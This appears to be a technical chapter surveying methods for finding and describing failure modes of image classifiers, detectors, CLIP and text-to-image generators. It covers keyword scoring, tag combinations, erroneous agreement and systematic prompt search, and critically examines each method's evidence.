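Generating thousands of images for every caption takes a lot of computation, and a full caption describes one kind of picture in more detail than a category needs. Kim and colleagues' Bias-to-Text method instead uses an existing validation set and reduces the captions to keywords. For each class, the captioning model ClipCap describes the images the classifier gets wrong. A keyword extractor then picks up to 20 words or short phrases typical of those captions. On one graphics card, captioning the 19,867 validation images of CelebA took about half an hour, and the remaining steps took less than a minute.

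Many of these keywords have nothing to do with the errors. The captions of misclassified waterbirds often contain "bird" and "species", but so do the captions of waterbirds that the classifier gets right. Bias-to-Text therefore gives each keyword a a CLIP score:

$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{wrong}}}\text{sim}(x,a)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{correct}}}\text{sim}(x,a)$$

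D_wrong is the set of images in the class that the classifier gets wrong, D_correct is the set it gets right, and sim is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of an image and the keyword. A high score means that the keyword fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85, "forest" 2.27 and "bird" −0.09. Two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2, so the published scores must include a scaling factor, presumably 100. With that factor, an average similarity to "bamboo" of 0.200 for the correctly classified waterbirds would correspond to 0.2285 for the misclassified ones. "Bird" fits both sets about equally well, so its score is close to zero. "Bamboo" is more specific than the dataset's label for these backgrounds, which is "land".

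The keyword describes the images the classifier gets wrong, not the feature it relies on. For blond people in CelebA, the keyword is "man", because the classifier associates blond hair with women.

### How well the score tracks accuracy

To validate the CLIP score, Kim and colleagues compared it with what they call subgroup accuracy and found a correlation of −0.95 for the waterbird keywords. Their subgroup accuracy is an AUC that measures how well similarity to the keyword separates correct answers from errors, not the share of correct answers in a group. For "bamboo" it was 0.29, so a random correctly classified waterbird is more similar to the word than a random misclassified one only 29% of the time. Since the CLIP score compares the same similarities for the same two sets of images, the strong correlation partly follows from how the two measures are defined.

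A fairer test uses ordinary accuracy, which Kim and colleagues also list for 20 keywords per class. All four waterbird keywords with a score above 1 had an accuracy between 36% and 63%, compared with 76% for the whole class. A high score was therefore a good warning sign. But across all 20 keywords, the correlation between score and accuracy works out at about −0.6 for landbirds and close to zero for waterbirds. Some of the groups seem to be tiny, which makes their accuracy unreliable. (Leaving out two waterbird keywords with an accuracy of 0% brings the correlation to about −0.4.)

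The score can also be low for a real weakness. The classifier's accuracy on landbirds was 44.4% for both "ocean" and "species in flight", but "ocean" scored 3.41 and "species in flight" scored −0.92. One reason is that the score averages over all the errors in the class, so a keyword that applies to only a few of them has little effect. If a keyword raises the similarity by the same amount for every image that shows it, the score is proportional to the fraction of misclassified images that show it minus the fraction of correctly classified images that do.

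| Keyword | Errors that show it | Correct answers that show it | Error rate | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 40 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 40% | 0.333 |
| In flight | 4 of 100 | 1 of 900 | 80% | 0.039 |

The classifier does twice as badly on birds in flight, but "forest" has a CLIP score almost nine times as high. The CLIP score thus behaves more like error coverage than error rate, so it makes sense to check the accuracy for each keyword as well.

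### Wrong labels and missing words

On larger datasets, Bias-to-Text found failures that nobody had planted. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes. An ImageNet classifier recognized 61% of the wardrobes in this collection, but none of those with the keyword "cave". The captioner had mistaken dark rooms in poor households for caves, so the caption was false but still pointed to a real pattern. Someone has to look at the photographs to notice the captioner's mistake.

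Keywords can also show that the label is wrong rather than the classifier. When Kim and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, the keyword "bee" came up for images labeled "fly" that the classifier had called bees, and the images did show bees. Similarly, the keyword "boar" exposed wild boars labeled "pig". Other keywords pointed to ambiguous labels. For example, a picture with the keyword "desk" was labeled "computer mouse" but also showed the desktop computer that the classifier had named.

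A keyword that names the class the classifier predicted is therefore a reason to check the labels. It doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because the captioner may have made the same mistake as the classifier. For ants, the keywords included "bee", "spider", "fly" and "beetle". The classifier in this experiment was CLIP, and the captioner, ClipCap, is built on CLIP, so the two are likely to share some mistakes.

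Other failures have causes that the caption leaves out. Wiles and colleagues show a crayfish that the classifier took for a chain-link fence. A person can see why from the picture, but the caption describes only an orange crayfish with two antennae, facing the camera. New images generated from this caption may not resemble the original, and if the failure rate doesn't rise, the method discards a real failure. The generator's biases also affect which failures the method finds. About 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature. The method can also miss a rare scene entirely, as it did with Persian cats in snow.

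Captions are least useful for specialized images. Kim and colleagues tried ClipCap on chest X-rays and got descriptions such as "broken nose". For satellite images, ClipCap produced captions like "city from the air", which are true of nearly every picture and so can't separate errors from correct answers. Each domain needs a captioning model trained on its own images.

### Combinations of tags

A single keyword can't describe a failure that happens only when several things occur together. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2023) therefore searches combinations of tags, which are single words such as "black" or "branch". A tagging model called RAM tags all images, including those the classifier gets right, so the classifier's accuracy can be computed for every combination.

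For a class c with accuracy A_c, a set of tags S counts as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

$$A_S\le A_c-a,\qquad A_{S\setminus t}\ge A_S+b\;\text{ for every tag } t \text{ in } S,\qquad n_S\ge s$$

A_S is the accuracy on the images that have all the tags in S, and n_S is the number of those images. The first condition requires a large drop in accuracy, typically a = 30 percentage points. The second requires the set to be minimal, so removing any one tag must raise the accuracy by a margin b, which is 10 points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four. The third excludes small groups, with the size threshold s set to 30 images in the main experiment.

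One classifier recognized 86.23% of ape images, but only 41.88% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". The accuracies on images not used in the search were as follows.

| Tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black | 73.21% |
| Hang | 70.09% |
| Branch | 69.23% |
| Hang, branch | 56.33% |
| Hang, black | 56.25% |
| Branch, black | 54.67% |
| Hang, branch, black | 41.18% |

Removing any of the three tags raises the accuracy by at least 13 points, so all three belong in the description. A search for single keywords would have found three moderate weaknesses but missed the severe one, which occurs when all three tags are present.

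With about 100 tags per class, there are roughly four million combinations of up to four tags. PRIME tries them all except those with too few images. On Living17, a set of 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes, this took less than five minutes and produced 132 failure modes. A search this large can also find failure modes by luck. If a class has an accuracy of 86%, a random group of 30 images would fall 30 points below it only about once in 70,000 tries, but four million tries could still yield dozens of such groups. The true number should be lower, because most combinations have too few images to qualify. On unseen images, about 86% of the 132 failure modes again showed a drop of at least 25 points, which suggests that luck explains only a minority of them.

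Rezaei and colleagues reversed the usual order because images that lie close together in an embedding space often have little in common that a person would name. They tested this with CelebA's 40 attributes. Two faces that shared at least five attributes were farther apart in CLIP's space than a random pair 34% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. About three attributes were each common to at least 80% of a face's 50 nearest neighbors, yet the dataset typically contained 50 other faces that shared seven or eight attributes with that face. A cluster therefore tends to mix images with different attributes, and a phrase for the whole cluster fits only some of them. In their comparison, Domino described one group of misclassified foxes as "a photo of the titanic sinking". Neighboring faces may still share something that the 40 attributes leave out, however.

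PRIME depends on the tagger in a similar way. On 100 butterfly photographs, 87% of the tags RAM assigned were right, and it found 82% of the tags that applied. If it misses tags independently, only about 55% of the images that show three properties will have all three tags, since 0.82³ ≈ 0.55. Longer combinations of tags therefore miss many of the images they should include. Tags can also be ambiguous. One failure mode consisted of foxes tagged "zoo" and "white", but "white" could describe the fox or something else in the picture.

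### Attributes proposed by a language model

PRIME uses whatever tags its tagger produces. In *HiBug* (2023), Chen, Li and Xu instead start with a list of attributes that should matter for the task. For a classifier that detects lipstick, they asked ChatGPT, "Can you list some attributes to describe human appearance?" It suggested attributes such as age and hair color. They then used BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to find the possible values of each attribute from a representative sample and to assign every image one value per attribute. Comparing accuracy across the resulting groups then reveals the weak ones.

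HiBug also suggests why the classifier fails on a group. If the group has a high error rate and is rare in the training data, HiBug labels it a rare case. If the classifier's predictions depend strongly on the attribute, HiBug reports a spurious correlation. The lipstick classifier, for instance, tended to predict lipstick for women, because the women in its training data often wore it. Repairing a rare case requires more examples of the group, while repairing a spurious correlation requires examples that break the link. A group can have both problems, as waterbirds on land do.

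Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on 457 classifiers with a known spurious correlation. It found the right attribute in 84.9% of cases and the exact value, such as "male" rather than just "gender", in 72.6%. They estimated Domino's success rate at about 20% by multiplying its average precision in recovering the planted groups (50%) by its rate of correct descriptions (41%). This comparison understates Domino's performance, because a group doesn't have to be pure to get the right name. Domino's two percentages also don't come from the same set of classifiers as HiBug's results.

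HiBug's attributes mostly concerned the main object, so it could easily miss a failure caused by the background or poor lighting. *HiBug2* adds attributes for the background and for the image as a whole, such as its resolution. It finds some of them by showing a language model pairs of images from the dataset and asking how they differ. For others, it asks what could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. To keep the tags consistent, it drafts a list of values for each attribute, then checks the data and adds any that are missing.

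The extra attributes also multiply the combinations to check. *HiBug2* shortens the search by discarding every combination with fewer than 10 images. Adding a tag can never increase the number of images, so if only eight images show both snow and dusk, the algorithm can skip snow, dusk and a green car. The same shortcut doesn't work for accuracy, which can rise or fall with each added tag. The algorithm also builds triples only from surviving pairs, which makes it about 510 times faster than trying every combination. Finally, it removes combinations on which the model does better than on a simpler version of the same group.

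The result can still be very long. *HiBug2* reports about 500 error slices for CLIP as an image classifier. It also predicts that the model will do poorly on some combinations of tags that the validation set doesn't contain, which it finds by, for instance, substituting one tag for another. Accuracy fell by up to 64.6% on these combinations, so some of the predictions were right.

### Sentences from a fixed list

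Tags describe what is in an image but not always the conditions in which it was taken. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) instead choose descriptions from a prepared list of whole sentences, such as "An image taken at night". The sentences are written in advance, but the method clusters the images before it assigns sentences to each cluster. It doesn't need correct labels, because it treats images as hard when the model's predictions are uncertain and as easy otherwise. It then clusters the hard and easy images separately.

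For each hard cluster, the method finds the most similar easy cluster and looks for sentences that fit the hard cluster better than the easy one. Suppose "a city street" has a CLIP similarity of 0.29 to both clusters, while "taken in rainy weather" has 0.27 to the hard cluster and 0.19 to the easy one. "A city street" fits the hard cluster best, but it can't explain why those images are hard because it fits the easy cluster equally well. "Taken in rainy weather" is the better candidate explanation because its similarity differs more between the two clusters.

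Csurka and colleagues also define when a result is correct. A sentence describes a failure mode if the model's average performance on the images that match the sentence is more than a margin β below the overall average. They tested the method on a model that labels every pixel of a street scene and had been trained only on scenes in clear daylight. On three more varied collections of driving scenes, the method identified night, tunnels and reflections on the road, among other things.

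On one of these collections, which covers many kinds of weather, the method also chose fog and rain. Both counted as false positives because the model's performance in them was not far enough below the collection's average, which is itself low because the collection contains so much bad weather. On another collection, fog and rain did count as failure modes. For an engineer who wants to know whether the model is safe to use in fog, performance in clear daylight is therefore a better baseline than the collection's average.

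Comparing clusters can also hide a real failure. In the bad-weather collection, the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes, so the contrasting methods missed "taken at night". Choosing the best-fitting sentences without comparing clusters found it.

The choice of sentences limits what the method can find. When the list mainly named objects, only five sentences, including "showing a tunnel" and "showing snow", met the definition of a failure mode. A list written by a language model contained many versions of the same idea, such as "enigmatic night" and "mesmerizing moonlight", which filled the few places available for each cluster.

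### Hypotheses about single objects

Neither tags nor descriptions of whole images work well for models that detect several objects in one picture. If a detector finds nine faces and misses the tenth because a hand covers it, marking the whole image as an error counts the nine detected faces as errors too. *GH-ESD*, first published in December 2025, therefore tests hypotheses about individual objects, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" would not specify which of the two is in front.

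The hypotheses come from two sources. A language model reads a description of the task and lists what could go wrong. A vision-language model, which can take both images and text, describes objects in the dataset, and the language model turns recurring features of these descriptions into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then looks at each object and answers whether the hypothesis applies. Instead of taking the answer at face value, *GH-ESD* computes a matching score from the raw scores z that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no":

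$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

With z = 3 for "yes" and z = 1 for "no", the matching score is 0.88. In a small test, this scoring method worked about twice as well as asking the model for a number.

If a hypothesis describes a real failure mode, the detector should make more mistakes on objects that match it more strongly. *GH-ESD* sorts the objects that score above 0.5 by their score and moves a window along the list. It fits a straight line to the errors in each window and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. "Very distant cars" failed this test because the errors showed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of cars hidden by trees to decide.

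The test is weaker than it sounds, because a window may contain as few as five objects. If their scores are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and the detector misses the last two, the slope is 30. Taking the steepest of many windows makes such chance results more likely. A second version is more convincing. It requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error, with p < 0.05, and its results remained stable after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was about the same, at 0.78 against 0.77 for the first version.

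The researchers built a benchmark for this kind of failure. Three experts defined 21 failure modes of object detectors, and annotators marked the objects that belonged to each. *GH-ESD* produced 102 hypotheses, and *HiBug2* produced 3,666 tag combinations. A language model judged that 74% of *GH-ESD*'s hypotheses matched one of the experts' failure modes, and that together they covered 90% of those modes. For *HiBug2*, the figures were 36% and 71%. An engineer could read *GH-ESD*'s shorter list in an afternoon.

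The comparison is somewhat biased toward *GH-ESD*, because the experts also wrote their failure modes as sentences and the judge was the same language model that had proposed the hypotheses. *GH-ESD*'s lead is smaller in the human annotations. Among the ten objects that best matched each failure mode, 73% were correct for *GH-ESD* and 63% for *HiBug2*. Among the top five, 78% were correct for *GH-ESD* and 73% for *HiBug2*, or 77% when *HiBug2* used the same language model as *GH-ESD*.

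Most of this success came from failures that a language model could anticipate without seeing the data. Hypotheses based only on the task description reached 62% on the top-ten measure, those based only on the data reached 21%, and the two together reached 73%. Looking at the data thus adds failures that the model would not have suggested otherwise, but it does not replace prior knowledge of common failures.

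## Finding failures without labels from erroneous agreement

When two inputs with different meanings get the same output, at least one output must be wrong, so erroneous agreement can expose failures without labels. If an image generator draws the same shelf for "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", it has made a mistake, and we can tell without specifying what either picture should look like. The comparison doesn't show which picture is wrong, but we can describe the failure mode without knowing that.

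### When agreement is an error

The inference only works if the difference in meaning should affect the output. For example, a generator can correctly draw the same house for "a nice house" and "a lovely house."

The same agreement can be harmless in an image generator but an error in a video generator. One photograph can fit both "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion", because a still image doesn't show whether the blades are turning, whereas a video does. When Tong and colleagues asked VideoFusion, an open text-to-video system, for a wind turbine at rest, it produced a video of a spinning one.

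Comparing outputs directly is also slow, since some of the generators that Tong and colleagues tested in 2023 took more than a minute per output. They compared embeddings instead, because many generators at the time first passed the prompt through CLIP's text encoder. A generator that receives only the embedding can't distinguish two prompts with identical embeddings, though it might distinguish two whose embeddings are merely close.

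### Pairs of captions

MultiMon, the system Tong and colleagues built on this idea, works in three steps.

1. **Scrape.** MultiMon compares every pair of captions in a large collection. It looks for pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically but that DistilRoBERTa, a text-only language model, gives a similarity below 0.7. DistilRoBERTa thus serves as the judge of whether two captions differ in meaning. The COCO collection has 616,767 captions, which form about 190 billion pairs, and 2.1 million of those counted as erroneous agreements. MultiMon keeps the 150 that are most alike in CLIP.
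2. **Categorize.** GPT-4 reads the 150 pairs and names general types of failure, each specific enough that someone could write new examples from the description. Two caption collections together yielded 14 categories.
3. **Generate.** GPT-4 receives one description at a time and writes 82 new pairs. A new pair succeeds if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

The third step tests whether a description generalizes, because nobody selected the new pairs for being similar.

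| Category | How the two captions differ | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | With or without a "not" | 100% |
| Quantifiers | "Few", "some" or "many" | 98.7% |
| Time | Past, present or future | 96.2% |
| Roles | Who does what to whom | 91.5% |
| Absence or presence | Whether an object is there | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | Where the objects are | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | Mood or connotation | 86.6% |
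| Number | How many people or objects | 72.0% |
| Near synonyms | Words with similar meanings | 65.9% |
| Intensity | How strong an action is | 62.5% |
| Subject identity | Gender, age or species | 62.2% |
| Action or state | What is happening | 41.5% |
| Attributes | Color, size and the like | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | Two senses of one word | 1.2% |

Some of these categories, such as negation and absence, overlap. "Near synonyms" is doubtful as a category because the closer two words are in meaning, the more likely the same picture is right for both.

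GPT-4 might have known about these weaknesses from its training, so Tong and colleagues also asked it for failures without showing it any scraped pairs. It named only two of the 14, homonyms and subtle differences, with an average success rate of 29.3%. The other 12 seem to come from the pairs. Homonyms appeared in both runs but almost never held up in the third step, so this category was probably a guess from general knowledge.

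The prompt has room for only 150 of the 2.1 million COCO pairs, or 0.007%. These are the most extreme cases, so a failure that is common among the rest may never appear in the prompt. Users can work around this by scraping only pairs about a particular subject. When Tong and colleagues kept only pairs relevant to self-driving cars, GPT-4 named five categories, four of which had success rates above 95%.

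### From similar embeddings to wrong pictures

High similarity between two captions matters only if the pictures come out wrong, so Tong and colleagues tested 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that differed only in starting from random caption pairs. For each pair, one of four generators (three versions of Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney 5.1) produced a picture from each caption. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which method a pair came from, then looked at one picture at a time and decided whether it showed the first caption, the second or neither. A pair failed if they matched at least one picture to the wrong caption or to neither. 80% of MultiMon's pairs failed, compared with about 20% of the baseline's.

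A failure rate of 80% is close to the 75% expected if the pictures gave no clue to the difference between the captions, since someone guessing between two captions gets both pictures right a quarter of the time. Pairs such as "a nice house" and "a lovely house" would fail at the same rate even with a perfect generator. The annotators also recorded whether the two captions describe the same images, so such pairs can be recognized.

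The failures also appeared in systems that don't use CLIP to read the prompt. Tong and colleagues tried 27 prompts on DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary. The failure rates were 70.8% and 69.3%, respectively. With so few prompts, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 86%. The prompts also came from figures in an earlier version of the paper, so the researchers had already picked them as good examples of failure. The results therefore show that many known failures carry over to these systems, but not how often the systems fail in general.

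Running MultiMon on T5 from the start gave eight categories with an average success rate of 77.3%. Tong and colleagues describe two of these, ambiguous pronouns and differences in time, as unique to T5. But differences in time are also on the CLIP list, with a success rate of 96.2%, so only the pronoun category seems unique to T5.

Findings like these can also expose gaps in a generator's content filter. Tong and colleagues informed the company concerned before they published.

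### Why CLIP similarity is a weak measure of success

MultiMon uses CLIP similarity both to choose the pairs that GPT-4 sees and to decide whether the pairs GPT-4 writes count as successes. The success rate therefore measures how well GPT-4 can produce more pairs that meet the search criterion, not how often a generator fails.

Tong and colleagues used human labels to set the threshold of 0.88. They plotted the share of failing pairs against CLIP similarity and chose a point where the share jumped to 65%. About a third of the pairs around the threshold therefore still gave two correct pictures. A category can have a success rate of 100% and a much lower rate of wrong pictures.

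Captions that differ in one short word are also likely to be close in any embedding, whether or not it encodes that word. This may favor finding failures with negation and quantifiers, where the captions often differ by only one word, over failures with homonyms, where GPT-4 may write two quite different sentences around the same word.

The human labels are better evidence because they don't depend on CLIP. But 100 pairs across 14 categories is only about seven per category, too few to estimate an error rate for each. The labels show that MultiMon's pairs cause many failures overall, but the ranking of the categories is based only on CLIP similarity.

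### Pairs of images

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies the same idea to images. Its reference model is DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. A "CLIP-blind pair" is two images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2.

The researchers looked at such pairs, identified what CLIP had missed and wrote simple questions about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. A model that gives the same answer for both images in every pair would get half the questions right but no pairs, and random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

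People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would have answered both questions correctly in about 92% of the pairs. Of the multimodal models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

GPT-4 then sorted the failures into nine patterns: orientation, presence of a feature, state, quantity, position, color, physical structure, text and viewpoint. It used the questions and answer options but not the images, so the taxonomy can contain only differences that the researchers had noticed and asked about.

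To test CLIP itself, *Eyes Wide Shut?* uses a second set with 15 pairs per pattern, in which the model has to match two images with two captions. Ten CLIP-type models scored between 19.3% and 39.3%. The largest, with five billion parameters, reached only 33.3%, and larger models did clearly better only on color and state.

Each pattern has 15 pairs, so one pair changes its score by 6.67 points, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting such scores individually. The best score for orientation was 26.7%, or four of 15 pairs, while guessing would get 3.75 right on average. The failure of all ten models to beat that score is more informative than the score itself.

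Multimodal models that use CLIP's image encoder did poorly on the same patterns as CLIP. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the correlation with CLIP's scores across the nine patterns was above 0.7. This is consistent with the models inheriting CLIP's weaknesses, but nine patterns is a small sample, and some patterns may be harder for any model.

### How newer models score

*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports MMVP scores from 51.5% to 69.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, depending on how it was further trained. Part of the apparent progress since 2023 may come from the scoring, because the paper reports "task accuracy", which may mean accuracy per question, and that is never lower than accuracy per pair.

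Models that work like CLIP have improved less. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), all of them scored below 6% on the image–caption pairs when they had to choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Random similarity scores would succeed about 17% of the time, because both correct pairings have to score higher than both incorrect ones.

The strongest models still have trouble with some of the nine patterns, particularly counting. On PerceptionBench, a test of visual perception, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 62.4% of the counting questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 52.9%, according to *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026). On the counting questions of *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol got only 10.7% right, and the newer GPT-6 Astra got 27.5%. Since the same model's accuracy can vary this much with the images, counting is too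 broad a category to have a single error rate. A useful taxonomy entry would have to specify what the model is counting and under what conditions.

### Similar embeddings can still hold the difference

Two embeddings can be very similar and still differ in a way that another model can detect. For example, the vectors (0.987, 0.158) and (0.987, −0.158) have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If the second number is positive for every dog facing left and negative for every dog facing right, a model that uses only this number can tell which way every dog is facing.

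Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested whether this happens in practice in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (first titled *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*). They used photographs of two household objects, one to the left or right of the other. CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 use the same image encoder, which stayed frozen while LLaVA was trained. CLIP compares one summary vector per image with the captions, while LLaVA's language model receives 576 vectors, one for each image patch. The researchers also trained two more versions of LLaVA, one with the patch vectors and one with only the summary vector.

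| Model | Single images | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, summary vector | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, patches | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Retrained LLaVA, patches | 84.5% | 68.9% |
| Retrained LLaVA, summary vector | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

CLIP's scores are what we would expect from erroneous agreement. If two photographs have nearly the same embedding, the model picks the same caption for both. It is then right about one and wrong about the other, which gives an accuracy of 50% on single images and 0% on pairs.

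LLaVA's scores show that the encoder's output still contained information about which object was on the left. Most of this information was in the patch vectors, since LLaVA did badly when it received only the summary vector. *Eyes Wide Shut?* measured similarity between summary vectors, so a CLIP-blind pair is good evidence of a failure in CLIP but weaker evidence of a failure in a system that uses the patch vectors.

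A single vector can also be enough if the model computes it with the question as input. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA into a model that, like CLIP, represents each image as one vector and compares it with captions. It got 95.1% of the left/right pairs correct when the prompt included the question and none when it didn't.

The encoder may still lose some details. On MMVP, converted to image–caption pairs, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 36.0%, compared with 14.0% for CLIP. Changing how LLaVA chooses its output words to give the image more weight raised its MMVP score by about 6 points, so not all of its failures come from the encoder.

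### Agreement can be justified

The other doubt is that DINOv2, the reference model, may separate two images that CLIP is right to treat as similar. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) examines the broader claim that CLIP's distances between images are unreliable because its training compares images only with texts. Supporters of the claim had pointed out that CLIP places some images of cats closer to an image of a dog than to another image of a cat. Herzog and Wang reply that a cat and a dog may share a pose, a background or a style, which a general-purpose embedding should represent.

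They repeated a simple test in which a model has to find images of the same animal. CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100 when it compared images with images and 99.3 when it compared images with text. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which are trained only on images, scored 81.8 and 84.3, so CLIP's training can't explain its lower image-to-image score. The word "cat" specifies what to search for, but an image of a cat on a sofa could be a request for either cats or sofas.

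How close two images' embeddings should be depends on the task. Two street scenes that differ only in the weather should be close together in a search by main object but far apart in a search by weather. In another experiment, Herzog and Wang reduced CLIP's embeddings to the directions that best distinguish the names of ImageNet's classes. This improved image search from 53.7 to 61.3 on average across 13 datasets, most of which define similarity by the main object, but lowered the score by 2.3 points when the task was to find driving scenes with the same weather.

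Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly disprove the claim they criticize. For CLIP-blind pairs, this means that a disagreement between CLIP and DINOv2 is only a reason to look more closely. MMVP provides stronger evidence because people confirmed a visible difference and wrote questions about it. A fully automatic search would need some other check.

### Failures that may be unavoidable

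Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that some erroneous agreements follow from the geometry of CLIP. CLIP represents each image and each text by one vector of length 1 and compares them by the angle between them. Suppose c and b are the embeddings of a car and a ball, and "red" and "black" shift an embedding by r and k. A picture of a car and a ball should be close to both words and far from all others, which puts it in the direction of the sum of the two. But then the sums for a red car with a black ball and for a black car with a red ball are the same:

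$$(c+r)+(b+k)\;=\;(c+k)+(b+r)$$

The embedding records which objects and colors are present but not which color belongs to which object. Such mistakes also occur with real photographs. In an example from *Unveiling Glitches* (2024), CLIP matches a picture of a man with orange boots to a caption about a girl in an orange shirt.

The argument about negation is similar. Kang and colleagues require that no text be less similar to "cat" than "not cat". Together with their other conditions, this makes "not cat" the exact opposite of "cat", and likewise for dogs. The similarity of "not cat" and "not dog" is then

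$$(-\text{cat})\cdot(-\text{dog})=\text{cat}\cdot\text{dog}$$

Yet the two negated phrases should be more alike than "cat" and "dog", because most pictures contain neither animal and fit both phrases.

This applies to real models only as far as its assumptions hold. The proof about colors assumes that "red" shifts a car and a ball in the same way, and that the picture of both lies exactly at the sum. But a picture can be closer to "car" and "ball" than to any other word without lying exactly there, so it can also have a small component that records the pairing, like the 0.158 in the example above. Kang and colleagues show that their result holds under random deviations, but training could produce non-random ones. One could also reject the condition that makes "not cat" the opposite of "cat", since both phrases are about cats. The argument is a good explanation of why these failures persist,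 but it doesn't prove that every CLIP-like model must have them.

The scores fit the argument. On a negation test where random guessing scores 25%, one CLIP model scored 41.5% and SigLIP, a later model of the same type, scored 26.3%. Kang and colleagues then trained a small network to compare every word with every image patch instead of comparing two summary vectors. This raised the CLIP model's score to 48.6% on negation and from 30.5% to 63.7% on a test of spatial relations. Like the LLaVA experiments, this suggests that much of the missing information is in the patches.

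Other confusions occur because the model has trouble telling two shapes apart, not because it assigns a property to the wrong object. In a test with colored shapes, *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) found that CLIP's mistakes were concentrated on a few pairs of similar shapes, especially pentagons and hexagons.

### Searching the prompts of an image generator

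MultiMon and MMVP both depend on what a collection of captions or images contains. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead write the test prompts systematically. Their system, FailureAtlas, doesn't need erroneous agreement because each prompt specifies what the picture should show, so a judge model only has to check whether the picture matches the prompt.

The prompts combine 758 things, such as "dog" or "clock", with 437 attributes, such as colors, materials and actions. FailureAtlas starts with each thing alone, then adds one attribute, then a second. There are about 7.4 million possible combinations. For each combination FailureAtlas tests, the generator produces 25 images, and the judge, Qwen2-VL-72B, answers multiple-choice questions about the thing and each attribute. A combination counts as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt.

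Two shortcuts make the search feasible. If the generator fails on "dog", FailureAtlas skips "jumping dog" and every other prompt that adds detail to "dog", which keeps each error slice as simple as possible. This rule assumes that adding detail makes a prompt harder, which is usually but not always true ("a red strawberry" may be easier to draw than "a strawberry"). FailureAtlas also uses a small network to predict which combinations are likely to fail and tests those first, which roughly doubles the speed of discovery.

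| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Thing alone | 162 of 758 failed (21%) | 91 of 758 (12%) |
| With one attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72%) |
| With two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37%) |

The failure rate falls at the second attribute because FailureAtlas only builds on prompts that passed. SDXL Turbo passed more of the simple prompts, so FailureAtlas tested it on more of the complicated ones. Its larger total therefore doesn't make it the worse model.

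The judge's mistakes affect these numbers. It agreed with people on 96% of the things but only about 85% of the attributes. For a prompt with one attribute, half the answers concern the thing. If those are all correct, the judge has to reject the attribute in more than 40% of the pictures before the combination counts as an error slice, so occasional mistakes will rarely create a false error slice. But if the judge consistently misreads a particular attribute, that attribute will appear to fail in almost every combination, which could add hundreds of false error slices.

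A list of 247,000 error slices for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also not yet a usable taxonomy. Because 84% of the combinations with one attribute fail, a combination's presence on the list doesn't mean that the generator does worse on it than usual. The vocabulary sorts the attributes into 29 groups and the things into 25, so an engineer can summarize the list by comparing the failure rates of whole groups, such as materials and colors, and then look at individual entries in the worst ones.

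Chen and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Things and attributes that the model drew badly were, on average, rarer in a sample of one million training examples. Rarity doesn't explain every failure, since the model also failed on fairly common subjects such as badminton. The search required about 11 million pictures for this one model.

### Counting and negation in newer generators

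Chen and colleagues also ran case studies on two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux.1-dev, which show how narrow a failure mode can be. Stable Diffusion 3.5 frequently failed to draw the requested number of tools, such as scissors, though the case studies don't include error rates for counting. It also tended to draw a red tomato when asked for a pink one, but it could draw a purple one. Flux.1-dev often failed to draw a gray camera but could draw cameras in other colors.

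FailureAtlas doesn't cover negation, because its prompts describe only what should be in the picture. MultiMon found in 2023 that CLIP's text encoder gave nearly the same embedding to sentences with and without a negation, but this finding doesn't measure the error rate of 2026 generators.

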